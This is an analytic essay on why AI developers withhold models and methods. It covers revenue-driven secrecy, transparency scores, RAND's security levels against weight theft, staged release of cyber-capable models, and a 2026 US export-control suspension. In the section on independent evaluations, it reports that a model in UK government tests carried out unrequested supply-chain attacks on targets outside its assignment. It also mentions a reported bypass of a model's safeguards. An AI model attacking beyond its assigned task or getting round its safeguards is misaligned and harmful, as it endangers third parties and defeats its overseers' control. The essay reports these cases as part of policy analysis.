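If a developer earns $200 million for each month it leads, it must lead for 5 months to recover the cost of a $1 billion model and 25 months for a $5 billion model. An investor who expects rivals to catch up within a year would fund only the cheaper model. To get funding for the more expensive one, the developer has to persuade investors that it can stay ahead for longer, and a credible policy of secrecy is one way to do so.

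The $200 million is an assumption, but its order of magnitude is plausible. Based on figures in its stock-market filing, Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 exceeded the cost of serving customers by about $2.3 billion a month. If a little under a tenth of that depended on having a better model than its rivals, the extra margin would be $200 million a month.

However, a higher cost also provides some of the lead by itself. The table shows estimates of how much, using the previous section's model of the lag. As before, algorithms improve 3x a year and hardware 1.4x. The estimates assume that the leader has no secrets and that the follower can afford a $100 million run on the day the leader finishes.

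| Cost of the leader's model | Lead needed to break even | Lead from spending alone, follower's budget flat | Lead from spending alone, follower's budget growing 2.4x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 5 months | 19 months | 12 months |
| $5 billion | 25 months | 33 months | 20 months |
| $10 billion | 50 months | 39 months | 24 months |

The lead that a developer needs to break even grows in proportion to training cost, but the lead that its spending provides grows only with the logarithm of cost. Above some level of cost, the developer therefore also needs secrecy or another barrier to break even. On these assumptions, that level is about $7 billion if the follower's budget is flat and just under $4 billion if it grows. No known training run has cost close to that much, so the leader currently doesn't need to hide its methods from this follower to break even.

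Spending gives a top company no lead over a close rival with the same budget, so the 5-month lead that even a $1 billion model needs must come from something else. I expect most secrecy at the frontier to be aimed at these rivals, because they could use a published method immediately. As a side effect, universities that could never afford the training run also lose access to the paper.

The calculation also holds the extra margin fixed as the cost rises, which may be its least realistic assumption. If a $5 billion model brings in an extra $1 billion a month, it recovers its cost in the same 5 months as before. Anthropic's sales have recently grown much faster than its spending on compute. A company in that position recovers its costs sooner, but each month of lead is worth more to it, so it has a stronger motive for secrecy even though the investor's condition is easier to meet.

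Premise 2 therefore holds if the sums at stake are future revenues. Rising costs strengthen the motive for secrecy only when they outgrow the revenue a lead can bring in.

### What developers stopped disclosing

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the number of weights and layers, the main training settings, the compute used, and the percentage of the training mix that came from each text source. A team with enough chips could learn a great deal from it about building its own version.

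In March 2023 OpenAI published a technical report on GPT-4 that covered the model's test results and safety work at length but left out its size and design, the hardware, the training compute, the construction of the dataset and the training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4". Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told The Verge that month that competition was then the stronger reason, although he expected safety to become more important.

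The timing fits the revenue explanation, since ChatGPT had come out four months earlier and shown how many people wanted such a product. But GPT-4 had also cost about twenty times as much as GPT-3. Because potential revenue and costs rose together, we can't tell from OpenAI's history which of them mattered.

In September 2024, OpenAI also began to withhold part of a model's output. When it introduced its reasoning model o1 in the post *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, it said that users would see only a summary of the steps the model writes out before it answers. It named competitive advantage as one of its reasons, along with user experience and the wish to monitor the model's unedited reasoning. A full record of how a model solved a problem is better training material for a rival than the solution alone, so hiding it prevents some of the leakage that Arrow described.

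Google has also become more secretive, though it started out more open. In 2017 its researchers published the transformer, which OpenAI then used to build the GPT models. In April 2025 the Financial Times article *DeepMind slows down research releases to keep competitive edge in AI race* reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and required more approvals before publication. The article relied on current and former researchers. If every important method reached followers six months late, they would fall another four to five months behind, according to the model of the lag. The true effect is probably smaller, because followers discover some methods themselves and learn others by hiring people who know them.

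These decisions by two leading companies may be unrepresentative, but they are consistent with Cottier's 2022 forecast that the top three developers would on average become more closed.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The most systematic record of disclosure is an index that researchers at Stanford and other universities have compiled since 2023. It covers foundation models, which are general-purpose models that others can build on. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, which has 100 indicators, each a specific piece of information that a company either discloses adequately or does not. The indicators cover the resources that went into the model (such as data and compute), the model itself, and its distribution and use.

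The team contacted 23 companies and scored 13 of them. Seven supplied reports on their own practices. The team gathered public information on the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, partly using AI agents whose findings it checked by hand. Companies could then discuss their scores and clarify or improve their disclosures.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. In 2025, IBM got 95, the index's highest score ever, and xAI and Midjourney each got 14. Training data and training compute, which an imitator would want to know about, were among the topics on which companies disclosed least.

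The fall in the average score from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025 overstates how much companies changed. Wan and colleagues revised the indicators in 2025 and added companies they had not scored before. The 2024 average was high partly because a new procedure asked companies to submit reports, which prompted them to publish information they had never published. Scores also depend on how much effort a company puts into its submission.

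Still, all six companies for which Wan and colleagues list a change from 2024 scored lower in 2025. Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between 2 and 6 points, which could easily come from the new indicators. OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. More direct evidence of reduced disclosure comes from the Israeli company AI21 Labs, which disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its overall score was among the best.

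The differences between companies only partly fit the theory. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a Stanford CRFM project website, shows that the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points for disclosing data, compute and other inputs as the remaining nine. Business customers may demand to know what went into a model before they rely on it. If so, disclosure brings in revenue. None of the three highest scorers (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) is a leading frontier developer, so they probably had less to lose by explaining their methods. But the revenue at stake can't be the only factor, because OpenAI has more to lose than Midjourney and still scores higher.

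Lawyers might advise a company to keep its training data secret even if rivals could learn nothing from it. A published list of the data makes it easier for authors to sue, and Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case.

The index also shows that open weights reveal little about methods. Wan and colleagues classed DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba as open developers, yet the three averaged 30 points, less than the average for all companies.

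### Meta's change of policy

Meta is the most useful case for separating the effect of cost on secrecy from that of revenue, because it spent as heavily as the companies that kept their weights private but published its own. It planned to have 350,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2024. Azoulay and colleagues put the chips' retail value at about $10 billion. In July 2024, Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters.

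Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained why Meta released its Llama models in an open letter called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He wrote that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so releasing them did not undercut its revenue as it would for closed developers. He also did not want Meta's products to depend on a competitor's model. In the terms of the break-even example, Meta's costs were high, but its extra margin from keeping Llama to itself was close to zero. Its decision to release Llama anyway suggests that high costs do not directly cause secrecy.

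Azoulay and colleagues suggested, with Meta in mind, that a "rogue" technology giant might be the best hope for competition among foundation models. Such a company could use openness to compete against other large firms while making its money in neighbouring markets. They doubted that Meta would stay open under competitive pressure.

Meta began disclosing less about its methods before it withheld the weights of any flagship model. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's transparency score fell from 60 to 31 between 2024 and 2025, while its leading models still had open weights. In a July 2025 memo on "personal superintelligence", Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", citing safety.

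In April 2026 Meta replaced its flagship model, Llama 4, with the closed-weight Muse Spark (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang*). Four months later it released Muse Glimmer with open weights. With the release, Zuckerberg asked the US to lower barriers to open models, according to the Hindustan Times' *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched*.

The cause of the change is unclear. Meta may have come to expect income from its best models, become unwilling to supply them to competitors, or acted mainly on the safety concerns. Its spending had also risen. Meta now decides on openness model by model. *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models* similarly treats openness in general as a competitive choice about how far to open each component, such as the weights, data, code and documentation.

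### When publishing pays

A company that publishes its research gives up part of its lead. This costs it roughly the extra margin it earns each month from being ahead, multiplied by the number of months it gives up. Publishing makes commercial sense if the benefits are worth more than that.

Recruitment is probably the benefit of publishing that matters most to a leader, since researchers like to publish. But a leader can afford to compensate them for not publishing. The $1.8 billion that a year's secrecy is worth in the example above would pay 180 researchers $10 million each. The leader can also let them publish work that is commercially unimportant or already old, such as work held back by a six-month embargo. I therefore expect the leading companies to keep publishing some papers to attract researchers, without revealing their best current methods.

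The other benefits come mainly from releasing weights and code. Outside programmers fix faults, make the model cheaper to run and adapt it to new uses, all without pay. If enough of them build their tools around one company's model, its design may become the standard, which Teece's account suggests is very valuable before an industry has settled on a dominant design. A free model also forces competitors to lower their prices, but this only helps a company that earns its money elsewhere, such as from advertising, cloud services or chips, because it lowers the price of the company's own model too.

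Publishing a model can mean forgoing a lot of income. According to Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path*, Mozilla estimates that open models do about a third of the world's AI work but collect only about 4% of the money. If so, closed models earn roughly twelve times as much for the same amount of work. Mozilla campaigns for open-source software, so it is not a neutral source, and some of the gap must reflect the harder, better-paid tasks that customers give to the strongest models. Even if the true ratio were much smaller, a company that depends on selling access would be reluctant to publish its best model.

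A developer has much less to lose by releasing the weights of an old model, or of one that was never the best. Customers will not pay much extra for a model when they can already buy a better one, so a developer that is behind gives up little margin by releasing the weights and may gain users, recruits and outside help. The companies most willing to publish will therefore tend to be followers and companies with other sources of income. If a follower catches up and starts to earn a premium, it will have more reason to keep its next model closed.

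## National security as a reason to withhold models

A developer with no revenue to protect might still withhold a model if it feared what others would do with it. Companies and governments use the word "security" for two such fears. One is theft of a model, or the methods behind it, by a rival state. The other is misuse by a customer, who might use a model to break into computer systems or develop a weapon.

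A developer that fears only theft can sell hosted access to almost anyone, because customers never receive the weights. It mainly has to guard its own networks, buildings and staff. If it also fears misuse, it has to limit who can use the model or which requests the model will answer, even if the weights are secure. Ordinary customers therefore notice protection against misuse much sooner than protection against theft.

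A developer can withhold a model's weights, the methods used to build it, or the fact that it exists. National security concerns are a reason not to publish weights, since anyone who has them can remove the safeguards. Keeping methods secret mostly hinders rivals that have the chips to apply them. Hiding a model's existence makes it harder to target and keeps customers from asking for access, but it also prevents outsiders from preparing for it.

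### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, sets out what it would take to prevent the theft of model weights. It draws on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. The report lists 38 methods of attack, from cracking passwords to a military takeover of the building, and defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop.

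| Level | Attacker | Size of the operation | Examples of added protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor authentication, standard cloud security |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights stored only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million | Software that hinders copying, two independent layers of defence |
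| SL4 | Leading state hackers, in standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

The first two levels are mostly good practice that any technology company might follow. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. The measures at SL4 and above reduce productivity and convenience much more.

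The hardware limit on outgoing data relies on the difference in size between a frontier model's weights, which take up terabytes, and an answer to a customer, which takes up a few kilobytes. If a server can send out only one megabyte a second, two terabytes of weights would take 23 days to leave, but the same connection could carry over 100,000 words of answers every second. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful and almost harmless to legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. They also disagreed about how many staff should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless only a few dozen people had access, and others considered so small a number unnecessary or unworkable.

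In 2024 RAND judged that no developer could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. SL5's benchmark keeps weights off all outside networks except when they are in use for customers, and RAND thought developers would need new hardware to serve customers at that level. Until that hardware exists, a developer that insists on SL5 may have to withhold a model from customers just to prevent its theft.

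Outsiders can't easily tell how secure developers are. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, considered it impossible to say exactly which of RAND's security levels each company had reached. Google had described its Gemini 2.5 model as "aligned with RAND SL2". In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposed five similar levels for protecting methods, and said that most frontier developers might already be applying the measures at the lower levels. Engineers have started to turn the highest security level into concrete requirements for data centres in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*.

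### Guarding methods before weights

Methods for building AI models are harder to protect than weights, because a company can keep weights on a few well-guarded servers, while its researchers know the methods from memory. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, nevertheless argued in June 2024 that American developers should protect methods first. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he reasoned that stealing GPT-4's weights would do China little good without the methods. Stolen weights would become decisive once a model could automate AI research, because the thief could use it to develop its successor. But researchers were already developing the methods that would lead to such a model, so he concluded that the methods needed protection years before the weights did.

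He estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to roughly a third each year. Keeping a few years of methods secret could then give the same advantage as having 10 to 100 times as much compute. He guessed that American export controls on chips had raised China's computing costs perhaps threefold, so a leak of one year's worth of methods would cancel their effect.

Aschenbrenner thought the secrets could be protected because only dozens of people at a company need to know the details of a given breakthrough. He noted that quantitative trading firms keep secrets that an employee could pass on in an hour's conversation. He wanted developers to start by copying these firms' security. Later, with government help, they would vet and monitor researchers, move them into rooms secured against eavesdropping, and disconnect data centres from outside networks.

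His figure of 10 to 100 times as much compute assumes that rivals would not find the methods themselves. At 3x a year, that is two to four years of progress. But competent rivals can sometimes work out an unpublished idea within months, as they did with OpenAI's first reasoning model, and better security can't stop that.

Isolation also slows the research it protects. At the third level described by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, employees can't use their own devices for research, and managers divide sensitive work into compartments. The fourth adds strict rules on foreign travel, reviews of publications and social media use, and a ban on AI coding assistants that run on outside machines. At the fifth, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, remote work ends, and researchers may have to live on site. Compartments are especially awkward in AI because researchers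 often need to combine ideas from several areas. The participating experts mostly agreed that the highest levels would be very costly, but disagreed about whether the protection would justify the cost.

Aschenbrenner replied that keeping 90% of the current speed of research would be better than going at full speed and having everything stolen. Whether this is true depends on how fast the rival would progress alone. Suppose that, without stolen secrets, a rival's methods improve at a fraction r of the leader's full speed. Security reduces the leader's speed by a share c and stops all leaks. It then widens the lead only if the share of the leader's advantage that would otherwise have leaked exceeds

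c ÷ (1 − r)

If security measures slow a company's research by 10%, they are worthwhile against a rival half as fast when more than a fifth of the company's advantage would otherwise have leaked. For a rival 80% as fast, the threshold is half. Against a rival 90% as fast, even stopping all theft would only make up for the slowdown. Declining to publish slows a company only slightly, so it can make sense against close rivals, but strict isolation is worthwhile mainly against rivals whose own research is much slower.

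Aschenbrenner recognised that no company can easily choose the slower path alone, because its domestic competitors would overtake it. He saw this as a reason for all American developers to accept the same friction. He also thought introducing security gradually would disrupt research less than a sudden government crackdown later.

A second drawback of secrecy is the loss of outside scrutiny, which Aschenbrenner's own analogy with nuclear fission illustrates. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard urged Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements of how graphite absorbs neutrons, and Fermi reluctantly agreed. The German physicist Walther Bothe then got the measurement wrong. Without a published result to check against, the German project rejected graphite and chose heavy water, a choice that doomed it in Aschenbrenner's account. The secrecy worked because it left Bothe's error uncorrected. A developer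 that hides how it trained and tested a model risks leaving its own errors uncorrected, including those in its safety work.

The case for accepting these drawbacks also depends on how soon developers build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at complex knowledge work. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, argued that Aschenbrenner's prediction of imminent AGI rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. If AGI is further off, developers would endure isolation for longer before it protected anything decisive. Governments and companies also did not respond as Aschenbrenner had predicted. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later review of his forecasts, points instead to commercial deals and looser export controls.

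### Staged release in 2026

Stricter security against theft does little to stop customers from misusing a model. Developers have turned to staged release to limit this misuse, giving a model first, or only, to selected users.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave as the reason that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave access to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. These organisations were to find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. All eleven named partners are headquartered in the United States.

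Eight weeks later, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, many of them in industries such as power, water and healthcare. It chose organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. This brought the total to around 200, reportedly including Samsung and NATO (9to5Mac, 2026).

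Anthropic did not regard this as enough. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. But the company had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release, and to its knowledge neither had anyone else. Such safeguards are difficult to design because a request to find a flaw looks much the same whether the user wants to repair it or exploit it. They must refuse enough requests to avoid helping attackers, but not so many that defenders can't use the tools.

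On 6 October Anthropic replaced the invitation list with an application process. Qualified security professionals can now apply for one of three tiers of access. All three include Anthropic's most capable models, among them Claude Mythos 5.1, with fewer blocks on cybersecurity work. The Glasswing members moved into one of these tiers. Access had widened twice in six months, with an interruption in June, when a US government directive led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models.

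In June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, or 8 to 14 months after the original announcement. If so, staged release gives defenders about a year at most before attackers have similar models, some of which may lack effective safeguards.

OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra's cyber capabilities instead of withholding the whole model. On 1 September it classified the model as its first to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its risk framework. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. Two days later OpenAI began giving a limited set of organisations a version that refuses advanced cyber requests, and said that paying ChatGPT users and software developers would get it over the following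 days. In its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI said it planned to expand access and loosen the cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, also with restricted access at first (Business Today, *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*, 2026). Restricting access at first does not necessarily mean a company fears misuse, since it might also want to test a new product or lack the chips to serve everyone.

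Under OpenAI's approach, how long a company waits for a model depends on what it wants the model to do. A company that wanted Astra to write ordinary software waited days after the launch, while one that wanted it to write attacks for security testing had to join a small group or wait for the rules to loosen. Anthropic's original approach delayed both uses, even though only the second worried the company.

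### The gap between internal and public models

The developer's staff were using the model before each of these releases. Some of Anthropic's partners had also been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the public heard of it.

Developers need part of this time for safety testing and refinement. But an August 2025 commentary in AI Frontiers argues that they also have a growing commercial reason to hold models back. A model that speeds up AI research helps its owner get ahead, and selling access would give competitors the same help. At the time, AI already generated over a quarter of Google's new code, and Google's engineers had an assistant trained on the company's private data. OpenAI had a model that had reached gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad but would not be available for months.

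Outsiders can't measure the gap between public and internal models because they need the developer's permission to test the internal ones. Government evaluators get some access before release, by voluntary agreement. Even when a developer announces a result, outsiders may not know how many attempts the model made, how much computing it used, or when the developer first had a model that could achieve it. If a model is released, its release gives some indication of how long the gap was, but safeguards may make the public version weaker than the internal one.

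Internal use before release affects any estimate of how far outsiders lag. Suppose the leading developer uses a closed model internally for four months before releasing it, and an open-weight model matches it six months after that release. Someone who depends on the open-weight model gets the capability ten months after it first existed. The two developers may still be only six months apart, if the follower also tested its model for four months before releasing it. The gap between release dates therefore understates how long outsiders wait, but not necessarily the leader's advantage over another developer.

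Society could also use the internal period to prepare. In 2025 AI Frontiers proposed treating it as an "adaptation buffer" in which cybersecurity firms would use new models to repair flaws before attackers could find them. Project Glasswing followed this pattern eight months later. AI Frontiers also recommended that the US government require developers to disclose more about their most capable internal models and let official evaluators test models earlier in development. Officials could then measure the gap, though the public might still have to trust their findings.

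### Are the warnings marketing?

A company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also telling investors that the model is powerful. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that some announcements about dangerous AI might count as "Fear, Uncertainty and Doubt", an old term for sales tactics that rely on worry, and they link these announcements to the enormous amounts of capital that developers need. A company that doesn't have enough chips to serve everyone may also prefer to say that it is limiting access out of caution.

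The terms of Project Glasswing are partly consistent with a chip shortage. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, about 0.6% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, so the programme took up little capacity compared with its normal business. A general release could have taken far more. However, a company short of chips can raise its price or start a waiting list without selecting users by how much damage an attack on them would do. Anthropic also gave the model to Google, a direct competitor, though it also sells access through Google's cloud business.

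Outsiders can check some of the claims about Mythos Preview without using it. Anthropic reported that the model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also reported a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The maintainers of both programs have fixed these flaws. For many flaws not yet fixed, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. Once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the text has not changed. This is good evidence that the flaws were real, but Anthropic picked the examples, and they do not show how much human effort or computing the search took overall.

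Independent evaluators have also tested how well models carry out cyberattacks. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found rapid progress even before Mythos Preview. Over the eighteen months to March 2026, the best public models went from almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it, at a cost of about £65 per attempt. None completed the whole attack. In July, British and American government evaluators compared the open-weight Kimi K3 with leading closed models. The strongest closed models took over a simulated corporate network in six or seven of ten attempts. In a separate test with 41 recent flaws in software used by web browsers, the most capable closed models ran code of their choice in about 20 cases.

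The UK's AI Security Institute also tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model completed an unrequested software supply-chain attack on targets outside its assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, did so in 6.3% of runs, as The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

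These results suggest that the warnings are more than salesmanship, even if the companies also gain from them. The results are weaker evidence of what would happen if everyone could use the models. The simulated corporate network had weak defenses, and the AI-run attacks that investigators have documented so far mostly exploited familiar failings, such as default passwords and outdated software. The July evaluators also switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Their results are therefore closer to what someone who stole the weights could do than to what an ordinary customer could, and the danger from a general release depends on how well the safeguards limit what customers can do.

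## Government control over who may use a model

In April 2026, Anthropic itself chose the first partners to receive Mythos Preview. Two months later, the US government ordered the company to get a licence before any foreign person used two newer models, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone in response. By July, according to press reports, officials were approving Anthropic's and OpenAI's lists of early users.

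The United States had restricted exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022, but it had not previously used export-control law to decide who may use a finished model. The legal basis for doing so is much less clear than it is for chips.

### Chips, weights and hosted use

The US Export Administration Regulations require a licence before certain goods, software or technology reach foreign persons. They are written for transfers of something identifiable from one party to another, so whether they apply to AI depends on what the foreign person receives.

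A chip is a physical good, so sending one abroad is plainly an export. The US Bureau of Industry and Security also claims authority over many chips made in other countries with American technology. Chips are harder to control after delivery, when the new owner can resell them or rent out their computing power.

Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, points out that export rules have long covered software, source code and non-public technical data sent electronically. Model weights are also files, so the government could require a licence for them by adding them to the list of controlled items, without a new legal concept. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export, called a "deemed export", so a developer might need a licence before some of its own engineers could handle the weights.

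A customer of a hosted model receives only the model's answers. To apply export law to hosted access, officials have to argue that the answers are controlled technology, that giving access to a model counts as releasing it, or that the chips' owner needs permission to serve the customer. The US government relied on the access argument in June 2026 and the chip argument in November.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

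In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which controlled chips and model weights but not the use of hosted models. The rule divided countries into three tiers for chip purchases. According to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*, 19 low-risk destinations could buy advanced chips more or less freely, 25 embargoed destinations (including China) could buy practically none, and all other countries could buy up to a limit.

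BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* created a new control category for the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models" (those with both civilian and military uses). The threshold was 10^26 training operations, about 300 times the compute used to train GPT-3. Open-weight models were exempt. The control would hardly have affected foreign customers of a hosted model, but it mattered more to developers that wanted to run their models in data centres abroad. Under certain conditions, the rule also applied to weights produced outside the United States.

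A fixed compute threshold goes out of date quickly. If algorithms improve 3x a year, then 22 months after the rule came out a developer could match a model trained at the threshold with less than a seventh of the compute. The threshold would also cover more and more new models as training runs grew. BIS would have had to keep revising the number, or replace it with a test of what models can do.

The Diffusion Rule never took practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, arguing that it would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations. BIS told its enforcement staff not to apply it in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The formal rescission came into force on 19 November 2026 and abolished the category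 for model weights, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The rule therefore provides no evidence on whether licensing weights would slow their spread.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 2 June 2026, about a week after postponing a nearly identical draft (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests to decide which models the framework covered. Developers could then give the government access for up to 30 days before any other outside partner, and work with officials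 to choose those partners.

The draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order also stated that this part did not authorise any mandatory licence to develop or release a model.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners.

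On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described it as an order to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

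The restrictions ended in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, as well as certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemptions did not cover Fable 5, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

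Mythos 5 became available again only to a set of American organisations. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it was still working with the government to restore access for its other Glasswing partners, both American and foreign. Those partners had to wait longer even though Anthropic had already vetted them.

In return, Anthropic agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", work with the government on protocols for future releases, and report malicious activity, according to Lutnick's letter as quoted by 9to5Mac. Anthropic also promised government evaluators earlier access to its models and their safeguards, and computing power for their tests. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

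### Disputed reasons for the order

The government did not publish the first letter or its reasons for sending it, so Just Security had to infer the likely legal basis from news reports. Lawyers have since described and quoted parts of the letter, but the accounts of what prompted it come from Anthropic, unnamed sources and commentators.

According to Anthropic, officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The company replied that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, and that less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce every result in the report. Anthropic argued that government recalls over such narrow flaws would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this view, and it ran the comparison itself. However, Hoefer mentions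 a security researcher who saw the underlying work and also considered it defensive research rather than a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards).

In another account, officials acted partly because a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might reverse-engineer or distil it. According to Hoefer, this account comes from a single source, and Anthropic says the government never raised the issue.

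There may also have been a political dispute. The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic's Fable 5* reports that, in calls shortly before the order, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that he was making a "bad decision". This is weak evidence because The Executive Brief is a news aggregator. Even if the account is accurate, the exchange could have been about a security flaw. Anthropic publicly called the episode a misunderstanding.

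The first account best fits how the restrictions ended. The government lifted them after Anthropic had trained a new safeguard that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks more requests that are harmless. But the duty to report malicious activity would make sense if officials were worried about hostile users too, so they may have had more than one reason for the restrictions.

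Because the reason for the order is uncertain, other developers can't be sure how to avoid a similar one. If the government acted because of a safeguard bypass, testing their own safeguards more thoroughly would reduce the risk. If it acted because it suspected foreign access, they need to know more about their customers. If its reason was political, neither step would help much.

### Whether using a model is an export

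Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS tell a company it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

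The second ground seems too narrow to justify what the government did. A risk that Russian military intelligence might use a model is a reason to keep it from Russia, but the letter required a licence for every foreign person. One Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, has employees in Canada and sued to have the directive struck down.

Both grounds also depend on treating access to a hosted model as an export. BIS said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. The opinions were still on its website in June 2026. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS did not already have that power. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026)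 similarly describes the order as extending laws about transferring technology to merely using it.

The government could try to avoid this problem by controlling answers instead of access. Under the regulations, "technology" includes information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks. Lawfare suggests that some of a model's answers could meet this definition. Users receive these answers, so a transfer would clearly have taken place. But the Harvard Law Review objects that the letter did not do this. It required a licence for the two models themselves and did not specify which controlled items their answers might help someone build.

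A control on answers would also restrict much less than a blanket ban, because most of what people ask a model has nothing to do with attacking computers. A developer with good filters could block the controlled answers and keep serving foreign customers. As Lawfare notes, the case for a blanket ban therefore depends on whether the filters work, which is what Anthropic and the government disagreed about.

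The best argument for the government's action is the need for speed. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* presents the case that if officials believed a bypass could give foreigners dangerous capabilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and debate the technical merits later. That may justify an emergency order lasting a few weeks, but developers would still not know in advance which models need a licence. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish technical criteria in a category it already keeps for newly controlled items, so that every developer would face the same threshold.

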